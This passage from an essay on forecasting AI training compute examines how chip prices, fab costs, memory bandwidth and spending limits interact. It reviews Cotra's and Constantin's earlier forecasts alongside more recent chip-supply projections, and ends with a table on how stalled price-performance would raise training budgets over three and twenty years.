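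Cotra's model also treats spending and prices as separate, although each affects the other. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion, more than the $196 billion that buyers spent on AI chips in 2025. A developer who suddenly tried to spend $300 billion on one training run would mostly push up prices, as buyers of memory did in 2026. If spending rose gradually, it would pay for new fabs and prices could keep falling. If spending then stopped rising, money for better chips and for more chips would become scarce at the same time.

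### The Transistor Cliff

In June 2023 Constantin argued that the computation used for language models could reach fundamental limits by the end of the decade. The argument started from the components of a training run:

computation = training time × number of processors × peak speed × share of time in use

Training already took months, so developers couldn't extend it much. Peak speed depended on smaller transistors, which faced two physical limits. Random thermal fluctuations would start switching transistors whose gates were only about 4 or 5 nm long, and the head of the industry's planning group expected photolithography to reach its limits around 2029. The essay treated factory costs as background, mentioning the enormous expense of using light of shorter wavelengths but not calculating what the industry could afford.

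Memory was the tightest limit in the essay. The speed at which processors could fetch data had grown 30-fold in 20 years, or about 19 percent a year. To keep the time spent moving data from more than doubling, developers could increase computation only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, while the trend at the time implied a 631-fold increase by 2030. If memory were the limit, GPT-5 would arrive in 2040.

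OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but estimates of training computation are a better test than a model's name. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, some 25 times its estimate for GPT-4. The growth that the memory argument ruled out until after 2040 therefore took a little over two years.

The argument failed because buying more chips also adds memory, and all the chips can fetch data at once. Constantin assumed that the number of training examples a model processes between updates would stay the same, but developers increased it, which let more chips work at the same time. Memory speed also grew more quickly than before. Nvidia's H100 fetches 3.4 trillion bytes a second, and its GB300, released about three years later, fetches about 8 trillion, a gain of roughly a third each year.

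The essay was more accurate about money. It said that if chips stopped improving fast enough, developers could stay on trend only by using many more of them at far greater cost. But it underestimated how many they would need. It projected that peak speed would rise 128-fold by 2030, in which case a 631-fold increase in computing power would take about five times as many chips. The doubling every two years that it reported gives only an 11-fold rise in seven years, so the same increase would take 56 times as many. Developers did buy far more chips, and worldwide spending on them rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025.

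The physical limits remain untested, since 2030 hasn't arrived. Constantin also described ways around them and thought stacked chips might carry the trend to 2040. She didn't expect AI to stop improving if computation stopped growing. She thought progress would then depend on better algorithms and new applications, and might even speed up.

### Forecasts that count chips

Some recent forecasts start from how many chips the industry can make. The compute forecast published with *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, projects that AI chips will improve by about 35 percent a year and that production will grow by about 65 percent a year. Together these would increase the supply of computing power 2.2-fold a year until the end of 2027. That was slightly cautious, because the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

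Production can grow this quickly without many new fabs because AI chips started with a small share of leading-edge wafers. If that share is 15 percent and total capacity grows 15 percent a year, AI chip production can grow 65 percent a year for about five years before it uses every leading-edge wafer. Until then, the main constraints are likely to be packaging, memory and the prices other customers will pay to keep their supply of wafers. After that, AI chip production can grow only as fast as the industry adds fabs.

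Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030 also treated packaging and memory as the main limits on chip supply, and predicted that electricity would run short first. The price of a fab matters little in both forecasts because they cover too short a period. Intel allowed about three years for its Arizona fab in the 1990s. At that pace, a fab started after 2026 will hardly affect chip supply before 2030.

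In 2025, the research organisation Forethought looked further ahead and considered what would happen if AI sped up the chip industry itself. It distinguished between AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that helps to produce more chips. Better software can take effect almost immediately, while extra production has to wait for factories and equipment. This feedback makes it less reliable to extrapolate factory costs over several decades, because the historical trend comes from fabs that people designed and built. If AI and robots could build fabs much more cheaply, Rock's law would no longer predict their cost well. But the first such fabs would still need capital and construction time, so forecasts for the next three years can't rely on this feedback.

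### Three years and twenty years

A simple calculation shows when a forecaster can ignore all this:

computation for a training run = budget × price-performance

If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, a constant budget will buy ten times as much computation after 2.5 × log₂(10) = 8.3 years. If price-performance stalls, the same increase requires ten times the budget. The table shows what a developer who now spends $1 billion on a training run would have to spend to match the original forecast.

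| Price-performance | After 3 years | After 8.3 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.5 years | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Doubles every 5 years | $1.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $16 billion |
| Stalls | $2.3 billion | $10 billion | $256 billion |

Even if chips stopped improving for three years, a forecast that assumed continued progress would overstate a developer's computation by only a factor of 2.3. If budgets double every year, the developer would reach the forecast level about 14 months late. Most forecasters' uncertainty about budgets or algorithms is larger than this error, so leaving out factory costs makes their three-year forecasts only slightly less accurate.

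Over twenty years, a stall would mean losing a 256-fold improvement in price-performance. To make up for it through spending, a $1 billion budget would have to grow to $256 billion. That isn't impossible, since 1 percent of US GDP would be about $540 billion by then if the economy grew 3 percent a year. But a forecast like Cotra's already assumes that budgets will grow to that 1 percent limit. It multiplies a 540-fold rise in spending by a 256-fold improvement in price-performance to get about 140,000 times as much computation. After a stall, only the 540-fold rise would remain. If budgets doubled every year, they would approach the limit after about nine years, and from then on computation could grow only as fast as the economy.

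Factory costs alone probably wouldn't cause a complete stall. If Cotra's 48-fold gain from design and cheaper production still happened, the twenty-year total would be about 26,000-fold, less than a fifth of the forecast. How far this shortfall moves the date depends on how much computation the AI needs, which Cotra estimated at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations.
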